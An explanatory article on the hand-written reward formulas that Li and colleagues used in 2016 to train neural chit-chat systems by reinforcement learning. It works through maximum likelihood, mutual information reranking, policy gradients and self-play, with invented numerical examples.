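# Hand-written conversation rewards for training neural chit-chat systems

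## Why did early neural chatbots give dull and repetitive replies?

Hand-written conversation rewards are formulas that score each turn a chatbot produces on qualities its builders want in a conversation, such as being easy to answer or adding something new. From 2016, researchers used these formulas to train neural chatbots for chit-chat, meaning open-ended talk with no task to complete. The training used reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries out actions and the ones that score highly become more probable. Researchers took this approach because the neural chatbots of 2015 answered "I don't know" to a great many messages.

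Chatbots are much older than neural networks that write. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), describes the earlier designs. ELIZA, from 1966, looked for keywords in the user's sentence and applied a hand-written rule to rephrase the sentence as a reply. When it found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase. Later systems copied a reply from a large store of human conversations. In 2011, Alan Ritter and colleagues built a system that composed its replies. It treated the message as a sentence in a foreign language and the reply as its translation (Gao, Galley and Li, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, 2018). When machine translation switched to neural networks, chatbot builders adopted the same networks.

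### How the model writes a reply

The network in question is the encoder-decoder model, or seq2seq, which reads a message into a vector (a list of numbers) and writes a reply from it word by word. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, illustrate it with a conversation in which one person says "ABC" and the other replies "WXYZ". The encoder takes in A, then B, then C, and updates its vector after each. The decoder starts from the final vector and computes, for every word in the vocabulary, the probability that it opens the reply. Once W is in place, the decoder computes the probabilities afresh with W as part of its input, and so on through X, Y and Z to a marker that ends the reply. Write S for the message and T for the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then the product of the probabilities of its parts:

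p(T|S) = p(W|S) × p(X|S,W) × p(Y|S,W,X) × p(Z|S,W,X,Y) × p(end|S,W,X,Y,Z)

Maximum likelihood training is supervised training that raises the probability of the reply found in the data. If the data contain "How old are you?" followed by "Twenty-five", each training step adjusts the network's weights to make "Twenty-five" slightly more probable after that question. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so the total probability of the other replies falls. Over millions of pairs, the model's probabilities settle near the frequencies in the data. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the proof that maximising likelihood is the same as minimising a standard measure of distance from those frequencies. Today's large language models still begin their training this way.

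Vinyals and Le trained a chatbot on 62 million lines of film subtitles, treating each line as a reply to the one before. It correctly said how many legs a cat has, but when asked about its job, it said it was a lawyer, then a doctor when they reworded the question. They found many of its answers short and unsatisfying. They suspected the training objective was at fault, because people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch, and predicting the next line does not capture that.

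A trained model gives probabilities for the next word, and there are different ways to pick a reply from them. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search considers more candidates by keeping several partial replies at each step. With a beam of two, the search might start a reply to "How old are you?" with both "I" and "Twenty". It extends each with its two most probable next words, giving perhaps "I don't", "I am", "Twenty five" and "Twenty two", then keeps the best two of the four and repeats. Replies that reach the end marker go on a list, and the chatbot gives the highest-ranked one.

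### Why the top of the list is dull

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained an encoder-decoder model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and inspected the ranked lists of replies it produced with a beam of 200. The top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", which is dull in the sense that it is generic and fits almost any message. Its average log-probability per word was −0.79, compared with −1.06 for "I'm fine" and −1.64 for "Twenty-five", the first sensible answer they picked out. In natural logarithms, these averages mean that a typical word was about 45 percent probable in "I don't know" and about 19 percent probable in "Twenty-five". Four dull strings made up 32 percent of everything the model generated, although only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained the words "I don't know".

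A phrase that is merely common in the data can dominate the output when more specific replies split the probability among themselves. Suppose that, in the data, 10 percent of the replies to "How old are you?" are "I don't know", and the other 90 percent are spread evenly over thirty different ages. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives each age a probability of 3 percent. A search for the single most probable reply therefore returns "I don't know" every time, even though the model puts 90 percent of its probability on replies that state an age. The same thing happens with "Where is he?" and "What does she want?", because their specific answers also vary, while "I don't know" fits all of these questions.

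So better training would not remove the fault. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a task with 20 equally good outputs and replace a fraction of the training examples with bad outputs drawn from a set of 10. A good output remains the most probable as long as the bad fraction stays below a third. If the task instead has 2<sup>100</sup> good outputs, as they suppose for the abstract of a scientific paper, the bad fraction must stay below about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. The more good outputs there are, the less bad data it takes to make a bad output the most probable. They also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a far larger language model than any chatbot of 2015, and found that its most probable output was an empty text for 70.7 percent of their prompts. Most of the remaining prompts were factual questions with a single answer.

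An obvious alternative to choosing the most probable reply is to draw one at random according to the model's probabilities. In the invented example, sampling would yield an age nine times in ten. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a biased coin to show that the most probable sequence can be quite untypical of what a model produces. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but it turns up less than once in a thousand attempts. Li and colleagues knew about sampling, but they preferred to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly rather than keep an inadequate one and add noise. Their own comparison on Twitter conversations shows how inadequate the existing objective was, because the beam of 200, which searches more thoroughly for the most probable reply, gave less varied replies than the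 cruder greedy search.

Split probability may not account for all of the dullness. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* using a translation system. A sentence and its translation match closely, whereas "What are you going to do?" has many good replies. To imitate that looseness, they shuffled increasing shares of an English-German training set, so that more English sentences were paired with unrelated German ones. Without shuffling, the system wrote translations 98.9 percent as long as the human ones. The figure fell to 92.6 percent with three quarters of the pairs shuffled and to 74 percent with all of them shuffled, while the vocabulary narrowed towards common words. Their chatbot wrote replies 81 percent as long as human replies. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much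 of the dullness it accounts for, because a randomly chosen German sentence is a much poorer match than one of several good replies.

Early neural chatbots gave dull replies partly because of how people trained them. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020), a baseline chatbot scored "I don't know" above the true reply for 71.5 percent of the prompts it had trained on. Tuning settings such as vocabulary size and the strength of regularisation (techniques that restrain a network from fitting its data too closely) brought the figure below 5 percent, without a new objective aimed at diversity. However, readers' average rating for interestingness rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for human replies. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) lists other possible causes, including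 that the message's influence fades as the reply grows and that the decoder becomes more over-confident with each word. These causes can all operate together. Current language models still converge on similar answers to open-ended questions, a pattern that *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces to their first stage of training.

### A score for replies that fit the message

Li and colleagues focused on the objective. The quantity p(T|S) measures how probable a reply is after the message, and a reply can do well on it by being probable after every message. Their remedy was the mutual information score, which favours replies tied to the message over replies that are probable after any message. In its plain form it compares the probability of the reply after this message with its probability overall, p(T):

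log [p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

They added a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to control how heavily general popularity counts against a reply:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

With λ at zero this is the old objective. Bayes' rule turns the expression into something more useful. It states that p(T) = p(T|S) p(S) / p(S|T), or in logarithms:

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Putting the right-hand side in place of log p(T) gives:

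(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term depends only on the message, which is the same for every candidate reply, so it cannot change their order and drops out. What remains is the score in its second form:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The first term rewards a reply that is probable given the message. The second rewards a reply that makes the message easy to guess. One can infer a good deal about the question from "Twenty-five" but almost nothing from "I don't know".

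To extend the invented example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 5 percent of all replies in the data, "Twenty-five" makes up 0.05 percent, and "How old are you?" makes up 0.1 percent of all messages. The scores in the table come from the first form.

| Reply | Probability after this question | Probability after any message | Probability that this was the question, given the reply | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
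|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 10% | 5% | 0.2% | −2.30 | −0.80 |
| "Twenty-five" | 3% | 0.05% | 6% | −3.51 | 0.29 |

The numbers here are invented, and the logarithms are natural. The two replies switch order once λ passes about 0.26. The second form gives different totals but the same gap between the replies, about 1.1 at λ = 0.5.

Each form has a practical drawback. The first can guide the search word by word, because p(T) also breaks up into word probabilities. But fluent phrases are probable phrases, so the penalty discourages fluent replies as well as dull ones, and Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies until they applied it only to the opening words. The second form needs p(S|T), which they obtained from another encoder-decoder model trained with messages and replies swapped. That model can score only complete replies, and there are far too many possible replies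 to score them all. They therefore had the ordinary model generate a list of complete candidates, then reranked the list using the new score plus a term for length. Both models still learned by maximum likelihood, and the score was used only when the chatbot replied, so the researchers could adjust λ without retraining either model.

Reranking can only choose among candidates that have already been generated. If 200 candidates are all bland, it picks the least bland one. Candidates from a beam search often differ by little more than punctuation. For this reason, Gao and colleagues concluded that reranking reduces blandness but does not eliminate it.

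On Twitter conversations, reranking roughly doubled the share of distinct words in the output. The ordinary model answered a message about a song played at the writer's parents' wedding by saying it had no idea what the writer was talking about, while the reranked one asked how old the parents were. For each of 1,000 test messages, Li and colleagues asked five crowdworkers to choose the better of two replies, with ties allowed. The reranked system beat the ordinary one by 0.11 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and greedy search by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). These margins are reliable but small, and the instructions favoured the reranked system because they told workers to prefer the more specific reply, which is very nearly what the reranking score selects. In a separate round without that instruction, seven workers rated each reply, and the reranked system averaged 3.84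 out of 5 for overall quality. No other system was rated in that round, so the result cannot show an improvement.

### Conversations that loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) looks beyond single replies by showing conversations between two copies of the reranked model. One conversation started with a supplied line, "Where are you going?". The second copy answered that it was going to the restroom, the first said "See you later", and the two kept repeating that phrase to each other. Another conversation started with a question about age and got a sensible answer, "I'm 16", but three turns later the copies were taking turns telling each other that they didn't know what they were talking about, or saying.

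Each farewell is fine on its own. "See you later" is a probable answer to "See you later", and anyone who knows the answer could easily guess the message, so both terms of the mutual information score are high. The score only compares a reply with the message before it, so it doesn't measure how the reply affects later turns or how often the same words have already been used. Li and colleagues made the same point about the fourth turn of the conversation on age, "I don't know what you are talking about", which they called a bad action because it left no way to continue.

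### What reinforcement learning offered

In reinforcement learning, a system in some situation takes an action and receives a numerical reward. For Li and colleagues, the situation was the last two turns of the conversation and the action was the next utterance. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. An encoder-decoder model is already such a rule, so they didn't need to build a new network. They could take a model trained with maximum likelihood to write plausible sentences and change its training objective.

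The method for changing it is the policy gradient, in a version known as REINFORCE, which makes sampled actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the sum over all actions of p(a) × r(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) its reward. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible utterance. But the slope of p(a) equals p(a) times the slope of log p(a), and this small identity turns the slope of the whole sum into an average over actions drawn from the policy:

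slope of expected reward = average of r(a) × slope of log p(a)

So it is enough to sample some replies, score them and adjust the model's weights accordingly. In practice researchers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of earlier rewards, which makes the estimates less erratic without changing their average. Suppose the baseline is 2, again an invented number. If the model samples "See you later" and it gets a reward of 1, the reply counts as −1 and becomes less likely, while a sampled "Wait, I'll come with you" with a reward of 3 counts as +1 and becomes more likely. Maximum likelihood training makes the same kind of adjustment, but only for the reply in the data and always multiplied by one.

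Reinforcement learning was attractive for conversation for two reasons. The reward can come from any source, because the method needs only a number, not a correct reply to copy. The reward can also arrive late. If the reward for a turn includes the rewards of the turns that follow, "See you later" gets a lower reward because it leads to a dead end, and a question that keeps the conversation going gets a higher one. Designers of systems that book flights or restaurants had long used reinforcement learning for this purpose.

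Those designers could check whether the booking went through, but chit-chat has no such test. Gao and colleagues name user engagement, measured by the number of turns in a session, as the natural reward for chit-chat, but note that training with real users can be expensive. For their 2016 system, Li and colleagues instead wrote formulas for what they considered the marks of a good conversation, and trained the chatbot without users, in conversations with a copy of itself. One of the formulas used the mutual information score to reward coherence.

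## How were the qualities of a good conversation turned into rewards?

Li and colleagues wanted each turn to invite a reply, add something new and fit what came before. They wrote a formula for each quality, and the chatbot receives a weighted sum of the three as its reward after each turn. The letter p stands for the turns of one copy of the chatbot and q for the turns of the other. The action a is the first copy's next turn, p<sub>i+1</sub>, which follows p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub>.

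### Ease of answering

*Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks's study of how conversations end, uses the term "adjacency pair" for two consecutive turns by different speakers in which the first limits what the second can be. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Someone who wants to hear about a particular matter can therefore ask a question, and the other person then has to use the next turn for an answer, or for something that passes as one.

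Li and colleagues cite this study for their ease-of-answering reward, along with work by the linguist Jens Allwood, who also considers what the listener is able to do. Allwood argues in *Obligations and Options in Dialogue* (1994) that a person who asks a question should want the information, need it and believe that the listener can supply it. The listener should consider whether they can answer and let the asker know. On this account, "I don't know" is a proper reply because it tells the asker that the listener can't help, but it also means that the asker misjudged the listener.

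To turn this into a number, Li and colleagues measured how probable a dull reply to the turn would be. They drew up a list of eight dull replies that they and others had often seen neural chatbots produce, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The reward is:

r<sub>1</sub> = −(1/N<sub>S</sub>) Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> (1/N<sub>s</sub>) log p<sub>seq2seq</sub>(s|a)

Here S is the list of dull replies, s is one reply on it, N<sub>s</sub> is the number of words in that reply, and N<sub>S</sub> is the number of replies on the list, which is eight. (The 2016 paper misstates the definition of N<sub>S</sub>, but *Teaching Machines to Converse* gives it correctly.) p<sub>seq2seq</sub>(s|a) is the probability of s as a reply to the turn a, according to an encoder-decoder model trained only by maximum likelihood. To score a turn, one feeds it to this supervised model, takes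 the logarithm of each dull reply's probability and divides it by the number of words in that reply. The reward is the average of the eight results with the sign reversed, so it is high when dull replies are improbable.

Dividing by length makes short and long replies comparable. If every word had a probability of 20 percent, the log-probability of the four-word reply "I have no idea" would be −6.4 and that of the eight-word reply "I don't know what you are talking about" would be −12.9. Per word, both come to −1.6. The reward therefore reflects how improbable a typical word of a dull reply is. A value of 2 means that such a word has a probability of about 14 percent, and a value of 3 means about 5 percent. The reward can't fall below zero and has no upper limit.

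The supervised model that scores the turns stays frozen while the policy changes. If the policy scored its own turns, it could raise its reward by making the eight phrases improbable after every turn, without making its turns any easier to answer.

Because the reward averages logarithms, a turn can score well even when one dull reply is very probable, if the others are improbable enough. Suppose that after one turn, the words of all eight dull replies have a typical probability of 10 percent. The reward is 2.30. After another turn, the typical word probability is 60 percent for one three-word reply and 5 percent for the other seven replies. That turn gets a higher reward, 2.69, even though the supervised model would give the three-word reply about one time in five.

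The list is also short, with only eight dull replies. Li and colleagues argue that other dull replies probably lie close to these in the model's vector space, so a system that is less likely to produce the eight is also less likely to produce the others. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no measurement to support it.

A more serious weakness is that the supervised model may assign a high probability to a dull reply even when people would find the question easy. In the ranked lists that Li and colleagues published in 2015, "I don't know" came top after "How old are you?", "What are you doing?" and "What is your name?". Anyone can answer these questions, yet a reward that relied on that model would treat all three as likely to get a dull reply.

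The formula also ignores a turn's context, because p(s|a) depends only on the turn itself. *On the Contextual Determination of Communicative Functions* (Allwood, 1995) gives an example of why context matters. The words "ice cream" are an offer when an ice cream seller says them, an order when a customer does, and a guess when a child says them after being asked by his or her mother what is in the bag. Each use calls for a different reply. Likewise, "Why?" is easy to answer after "I can't come tonight" and baffling after "Good morning", but r<sub>1</sub> is the same in both cases.

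A turn can be easy to answer without keeping the conversation going, as farewells show. Schegloff and Sacks introduced adjacency pairs to explain how people end conversations, starting from the exchange of goodbyes, which is itself such a pair. "See you later" restricts the next turn about as tightly as any turn can. Most of the probability goes to another goodbye and little to "I have no idea", so the ease-of-answering reward is likely to be high. On its own, this reward gives the chatbot no incentive to leave the farewell loop of the earlier simulations.

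### Information flow

The information-flow reward targets the repetition in that loop. Li and colleagues wanted each speaker to contribute new information at every turn. They cite no linguist for this, but the aim resembles one of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk. *Grice’s System*, a short summary of the maxims, states that a contribution should be "as informative as is required", and no more.

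The formula compares a speaker's new turn with the same speaker's previous turn:

r<sub>2</sub> = −log cos(h<sub>p<sub>i</sub></sub>, h<sub>p<sub>i+1</sub></sub>)

The two h's are the vectors that the encoder produces for the two turns. Their cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real encoder vectors have many more entries, and each layer in the 2015 models had 1,000 units.

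Comparing vectors instead of words should catch a speaker who rephrases the same point. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in 2015, when they added an older technique for making outputs differ from one another. It varied the wording but not the meaning, for example by replacing "I don't know" with "I haven't a clue". Two such sentences should have similar vectors, although this depends on what the encoder has learned.

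The logarithm gives the reward an uneven scale:

| Cosine between the two turns | Information-flow reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 or below | undefined |

When the cosine between two of a speaker's turns falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the speaker has gone from near-repetition to saying something clearly different, and the reward rises by about 0.6. Below 0.5, every tenfold drop in the cosine adds another 2.3, without limit. A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 adds 0.02, while a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69. The reward therefore rises fastest where the differences hardly matter, since two turns with a cosine of 0.02 already have almost nothing in common.

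The logarithm is undefined when the cosine of the two encoder vectors is zero or negative. This can happen because the vectors can contain negative numbers, since each number is the product of a gate value between 0 and 1 and a second value between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues give no rule for this case when they define the reward. One possible fix is to pass the cosine through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, before taking the logarithm. The reward would then range from 0.31 for vectors that point the same way to 1.31 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

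The equation in the paper also contains a slip. Li and colleagues write out the cosine as a fraction, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, but leave "cos" in front of it, so the printed formula takes the cosine of a cosine. Read literally, it would reward repetition, because two identical turns would earn −log cos(1), or 0.62, while two turns with a cosine of zero would earn −log cos(0), or 0. The sentence above the equation makes the intended meaning clear by calling the reward the negative log of the cosine similarity. The slip remains in *Teaching Machines to Converse*, and Jabri, Aboulbichr and El ouaazizi (2022) copied it along with the rest of the reward in *Improving a Sequence-to-Sequence NLP Model Using a Reinforcement Learning Policy Algorithm*.

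The formula compares each turn with the same speaker's previous turn and skips the partner's turn in between. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes the reward as a penalty on similar consecutive responses, which could also mean neighbouring turns in the conversation. A chatbot that echoes its partner is not penalised, provided that its own previous turn was different. In the farewell loop, the second copy had just said that it was going to the restroom, so its first "See you later" would not be penalised. The penalty would start when either copy said goodbye twice in a row. A speaker who alternates between two sentences avoids the penalty entirely, and Li and colleagues found longer cycles of this kind after training.

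*Learning as Conversation* (2022) deals with systems that convey the contents of a text. Its reward favours turns that cover more of the text and overlap less with the whole conversation so far. The text also provides some check on whether a turn contains information. Li and colleagues had no such text for open-ended chat, and their formula measures only how much a turn differs from the previous one. An abrupt change of subject counts as new information, and so does a random string of words if the encoder places it far enough from the previous turn. The formula also omits the second half of Grice's maxim, which tells speakers not to be more informative than required.

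### Coherence

A chatbot could therefore score well on both ease of answering and information flow while talking nonsense. Li and colleagues added the coherence reward to stop ungrammatical or irrelevant replies from earning high scores. Allwood notes that linguists have several pairs of terms, such as old and new or topic and comment, for how an utterance connects to the earlier conversation while adding something of its own. The information flow reward encourages a chatbot to add something, and the coherence reward encourages it to keep the connection, which Grice covered with the maxim "Be relevant."

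Li and colleagues measured relevance with the mutual information score from their earlier work:

r<sub>3</sub> = (1/N<sub>a</sub>) log p<sub>seq2seq</sub>(a|q<sub>i</sub>, p<sub>i</sub>) + (1/N<sub>q<sub>i</sub></sub>) log p<sup>backward</sup><sub>seq2seq</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>|a)

The forward term is the log-probability of the new turn given the last two turns, divided by N<sub>a</sub>, the number of words in the new turn. The backward term is the log-probability of the partner's last turn given the new turn, divided by N<sub>q<sub>i</sub></sub>, the number of words in the partner's turn. The model trained with messages and replies swapped computes this second probability. Apart from the division by length and a factor of two, the sum of the two terms equals the 2015 score with λ = 0.5. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the coherence reward is at most zero.

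The forward term alone would favor dull replies again, because it is the same quantity that ranked them first. On the 2015 figures for "How old are you?", a chatbot trained on this term would receive a reward 0.85 higher for "I don't know" than for "Twenty-five", and reinforcement learning would make the dull reply more frequent. To outweigh this gap, the backward model must assign each word of the question about 2.3 times as much probability after "Twenty-five" as after "I don't know", which makes the whole four-word question about 30 times as probable. This ratio is plausible because an age strongly suggests a question about age. The same ratio for a longer message would have less effect on the reward, because the formula averages it over more words.

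If the backward term were used alone, a chatbot could score well by repeating its partner's words. For example, the reply "How old am I?" makes the question "How old are you?" very easy to guess. The forward term discourages this to the extent that people in the training data rarely reply that way.

The score omits the term −log p(S), which is the same for every reply to a given message, so the omission did not affect reranking. It does matter in training, where the chatbot collects rewards over a whole conversation and its own turns influence which messages come back. The backward model tends to give common messages such as "See you later" a higher probability than unusual ones, whatever the reply, so conversations full of common messages can earn more coherence reward without being more coherent. Including the term would have offset this.

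Grice also asked speakers not to say what they believe to be false, and none of the three formulas checks for this. "I'm 16" is a coherent answer from a chatbot, even though a chatbot has no age. If it gives its age as 30 several turns later, it loses no reward, because the coherence reward looks back only two turns. *Learning as Conversation* describes rewards from neural classifiers trained on datasets about coherence in dialogue. One of these classifiers can at least detect contradictions, because it judges whether a reply follows from the conversation so far, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. Each judgement earns a fixed score.

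### Weights and scales

The total reward for a turn is a weighted sum:

r = λ<sub>1</sub> r<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> r<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub> r<sub>3</sub>

Li and colleagues weighted ease of answering at 0.25, information flow at 0.25 and coherence at 0.5, without explaining the choice. Jabri and colleagues kept these weights, arguing that a real person would soon abandon an incoherent or ungrammatical chatbot. They interpreted the weights to mean that coherence supplies half of the final reward and the other two qualities a quarter each.

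The weights would show each reward's relative influence only if the three rewards varied by similar amounts, because the choice between two candidate replies depends on how much they differ on each reward, multiplied by its weight. Nothing in the formulas ensures that they do. Ease of answering is an average over eight dull replies. A sum would make r<sub>1</sub> eight times as large, and it would dominate the total at the same weight of 0.25. Information flow can stay near zero for most pairs of turns, then rise sharply when a cosine approaches zero.

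For example, suppose the first speaker has said "I just moved here", the second has asked "How old are you?", and the first now has three candidate answers. Li and colleagues report that their chatbots gave the plain "I'm 16" before this training and the version that ends with a question after it. The remark about the train and all the scores are invented.

| Reply | Ease of answering | Cosine with "I just moved here" | Information flow | Forward term | Backward term | Coherence |
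|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 16." | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −1.20 | −0.80 | −2.00 |
| "I'm 16, why are you asking?" | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.50 | −0.90 | −2.40 |
| "The train leaves at nine." | 2.60 | 0.03 | 3.51 | −2.40 | −1.80 | −4.20 |

The plain answer is the most coherent. The added question makes a dull reply less likely, at some cost in coherence because the longer sentence is less predictable. The remark about the train has little to do with anything that came before, so it does worst on coherence and best on information flow. A different answer wins under each of these sets of weights:

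| Weights for ease, flow and coherence | "I'm 16." | "I'm 16, why are you asking?" | "The train leaves at nine." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 (Li and colleagues) | −0.37 | **−0.28** | −0.57 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | **−1.35** | −1.55 | −2.75 |
| One third each | 0.17 | 0.43 | **0.64** |

If ease of answering and information flow share the remaining weight equally, the plain answer wins when the weight on coherence is above about 0.6, and the train wins when it is below about 0.4. These boundaries depend on the invented scores. Li and colleagues describe the weighted sum as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

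In the row with their weights, the two sensible answers show that coherence's weight of 0.5 does not give it half of the influence. Adding the question raises ease of answering by 1.0, a gain of 0.25 after weighting, and lowers coherence by 0.4, a weighted loss of 0.20. Ease of answering therefore affects the total more than coherence does here, although its weight is half as large. The small gain on information flow adds another 0.05.

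Under the same weights, the remark about the train scores clearly below the best answer when its cosine is 0.03, but higher than both other answers when its cosine is below about 0.009. At 0.001 its total is 0.28, compared with −0.28 for the answer with the question. A reader would see no difference, because a cosine of 0.03 and one of 0.001 both mean that the remark is unrelated to what the speaker said before.

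## How does a chatbot learn from simulated conversations with itself?

Li and colleagues had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other to produce conversations for the reward formulas to score. They first trained the chatbot in two other stages, because a chatbot that gives dull replies would fill its practice conversations with them and have little else to learn from. They compare this approach to that of AlphaGo, a program that learned from human Go games before playing against itself.

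### Preparing the chatbot

The first stage was maximum likelihood training on about 80 million message-reply pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Each reply was a single line, and its message was the two lines before it, joined together. The network also used attention. For each word of the reply, the decoder computed a weighted average of the vectors for all the words in the message, so it didn't have to rely on the encoder's final vector alone.

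The second stage trained this model to produce replies with a high mutual information score. Li and colleagues had used the score in 2015 only for reranking, and now they made it the reward. The policy started with the weights of the supervised model and sampled a list of candidate replies to each message. Two frozen models, the ordinary one and the one trained with messages and replies swapped, supplied the score for each candidate. The policy gradient then adjusted the weights:

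∇J(θ) ≈ ∇log p<sub>RL</sub>(a|p<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>) × [m(a) − b]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J for the expected score and ∇ for the slope with respect to each weight. The sampled reply is a, its mutual information score is m(a), and b is the baseline. The method can reinforce only replies that the policy samples, so the supervised start matters. A network with random weights would produce strings of unrelated words and almost never a good reply.

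*Teaching Machines to Converse* includes a short proof that the baseline doesn't distort the average update. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one whatever the weights are, so their slopes add up to zero, and they still do when every slope is multiplied by the same baseline, b. The proof requires b to be the same for every reply. Li and colleagues took their baseline from an additional neural network whose inputs were the message and the generated reply, but they don't say whether it received the whole reply or only the words before the one being adjusted. If it received the whole reply, it could learn to predict the score exactly, and the updates would shrink to zero. The proof would still hold word by word if it received only the earlier words.

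Li and colleagues also introduced reinforcement learning gradually, starting at the end of each reply. For a reply of T words, they trained the first L words with the maximum likelihood objective and the remaining T − L words on the reward. In an eight-word reply with L set to six, the policy would compose only the last two words. They then lowered L step by step to zero, until the policy composed entire replies.

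### From one opening message to 3,125 conversations

The third stage was the self-play simulation. Each conversation started with a message from the subtitles, and Li and colleagues wanted to avoid messages that are hard to answer, such as "Why?". From 10 million messages they kept the 0.8 million that were least likely, according to the model, to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". This filter is nearly the same as the ease-of-answering reward, but uses one dull reply instead of eight. The chatbot therefore practised only on the 8 percent of openings that looked easiest to answer, although a person chatting with it could start with "Why?".

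The first copy encodes the opening message and generates a reply. The second copy encodes that reply together with the message before it and generates its own, which goes back to the first copy, and so on. At each step the simulation generates five candidate replies. If every candidate opens a separate branch, the number of possible conversations multiplies by five with each turn:

| Simulated turns | Different conversations from one opening message |
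|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 5 | 3,125 |

Li and colleagues started with two turns and gradually increased the number, stopping at five because of this growth. A full tree of five turns contains 3,905 replies, so one pass through all 0.8 million openings at that length would require about 3.1 billion replies. The number of turns is the main cause, although they write that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the candidate list. Doubling the list to ten candidates would give 100,000 conversations per opening, while doubling the length to ten turns would give almost 10 million. They name the small number of candidates and turns they could use as a problem with their system.

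### One update in numbers

The aim in this stage is to raise the expected sum of the rewards in a conversation. The gradient for one simulated conversation of T turns is:

∇J(θ) ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇log p(a<sub>i</sub>|p<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>) × Σ<sub>i</sub> R(a<sub>i</sub>, [p<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>])

Both sums run over all the turns, and R is the weighted reward for a turn. The first sum gives the direction to change the model's weights to make the turns of this conversation more probable. The second is the total reward, which determines how far to change the weights and whether to change them in that direction or the opposite one.

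In an invented two-turn example, the opening message is "I'm off to the station", and the policy can give only three replies to it. It keeps a score for each reply and converts the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The first copy of the policy samples "I'll come with you", which gets a reward of 0.9. The second copy answers "I don't know what you mean", which gets −0.2, so the total reward is 0.7.

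For a policy of this kind, the slope of the sampled reply's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. The slope with respect to any other reply's score is the negative of that other reply's probability. Each score changes by its slope times the total reward times a step size, which is 0.5 here, far larger than in real training.

| Reply | Probability before | Slope | Change in score | Probability after |
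|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See you later." | 60% | −0.6 | −0.210 | 50.3% |
| "I'll come with you." | 30% | 0.7 | 0.245 | 39.7% |
| "Which station?" | 10% | −0.1 | −0.035 | 10.0% |

"I'll come with you" gains almost ten percentage points, nearly all of them from "See you later". It would have gained more if the second copy had given a better answer, because its own reward of 0.9 would not have been reduced by 0.2.

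The second turn also gets the multiplier 0.7, even though its own reward was negative. Suppose that turn, "I don't know what you mean", had a probability of 50 percent and there was one alternative. The update raises its probability to 58.7 percent. If the update had used only that turn's own reward, the probability would have fallen to 47.5 percent. Li and colleagues' formula assigns the reward of the whole conversation to every turn, so a bad turn in a good conversation becomes more likely.

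This error averages out over many conversations. The first copy has already received its 0.9 when the second copy starts to answer, so every possible answer gets the same 0.9 added to its multiplier. The 0.9 acts as a baseline, and the proof above shows that a baseline has no effect on the average update. But it makes each update less reliable, and more so in longer conversations, where the fifth turn's multiplier includes the rewards of four earlier turns that it couldn't influence.

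*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by crediting each turn only with its own reward and the discounted rewards of later turns. With a discount of one half, the first turn in the example would get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second would get −0.2.

A real policy generates each reply word by word, rather than keeping a score for each complete reply. Every word in "I'll come with you" therefore gets the same multiplier, whether or not it contributed to the reward. Saleh and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty, because a reward that depends on several turns has to change the probabilities of particular words, and their system chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Programs that learn to play Atari games by reinforcement learning choose from only tens of actions.

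### A memory of two turns

The policy in the 2016 system takes only the last two turns of the conversation as input. The three reward formulas don't use earlier turns either, but this limit leaves the policy with no record of what either copy said before then.

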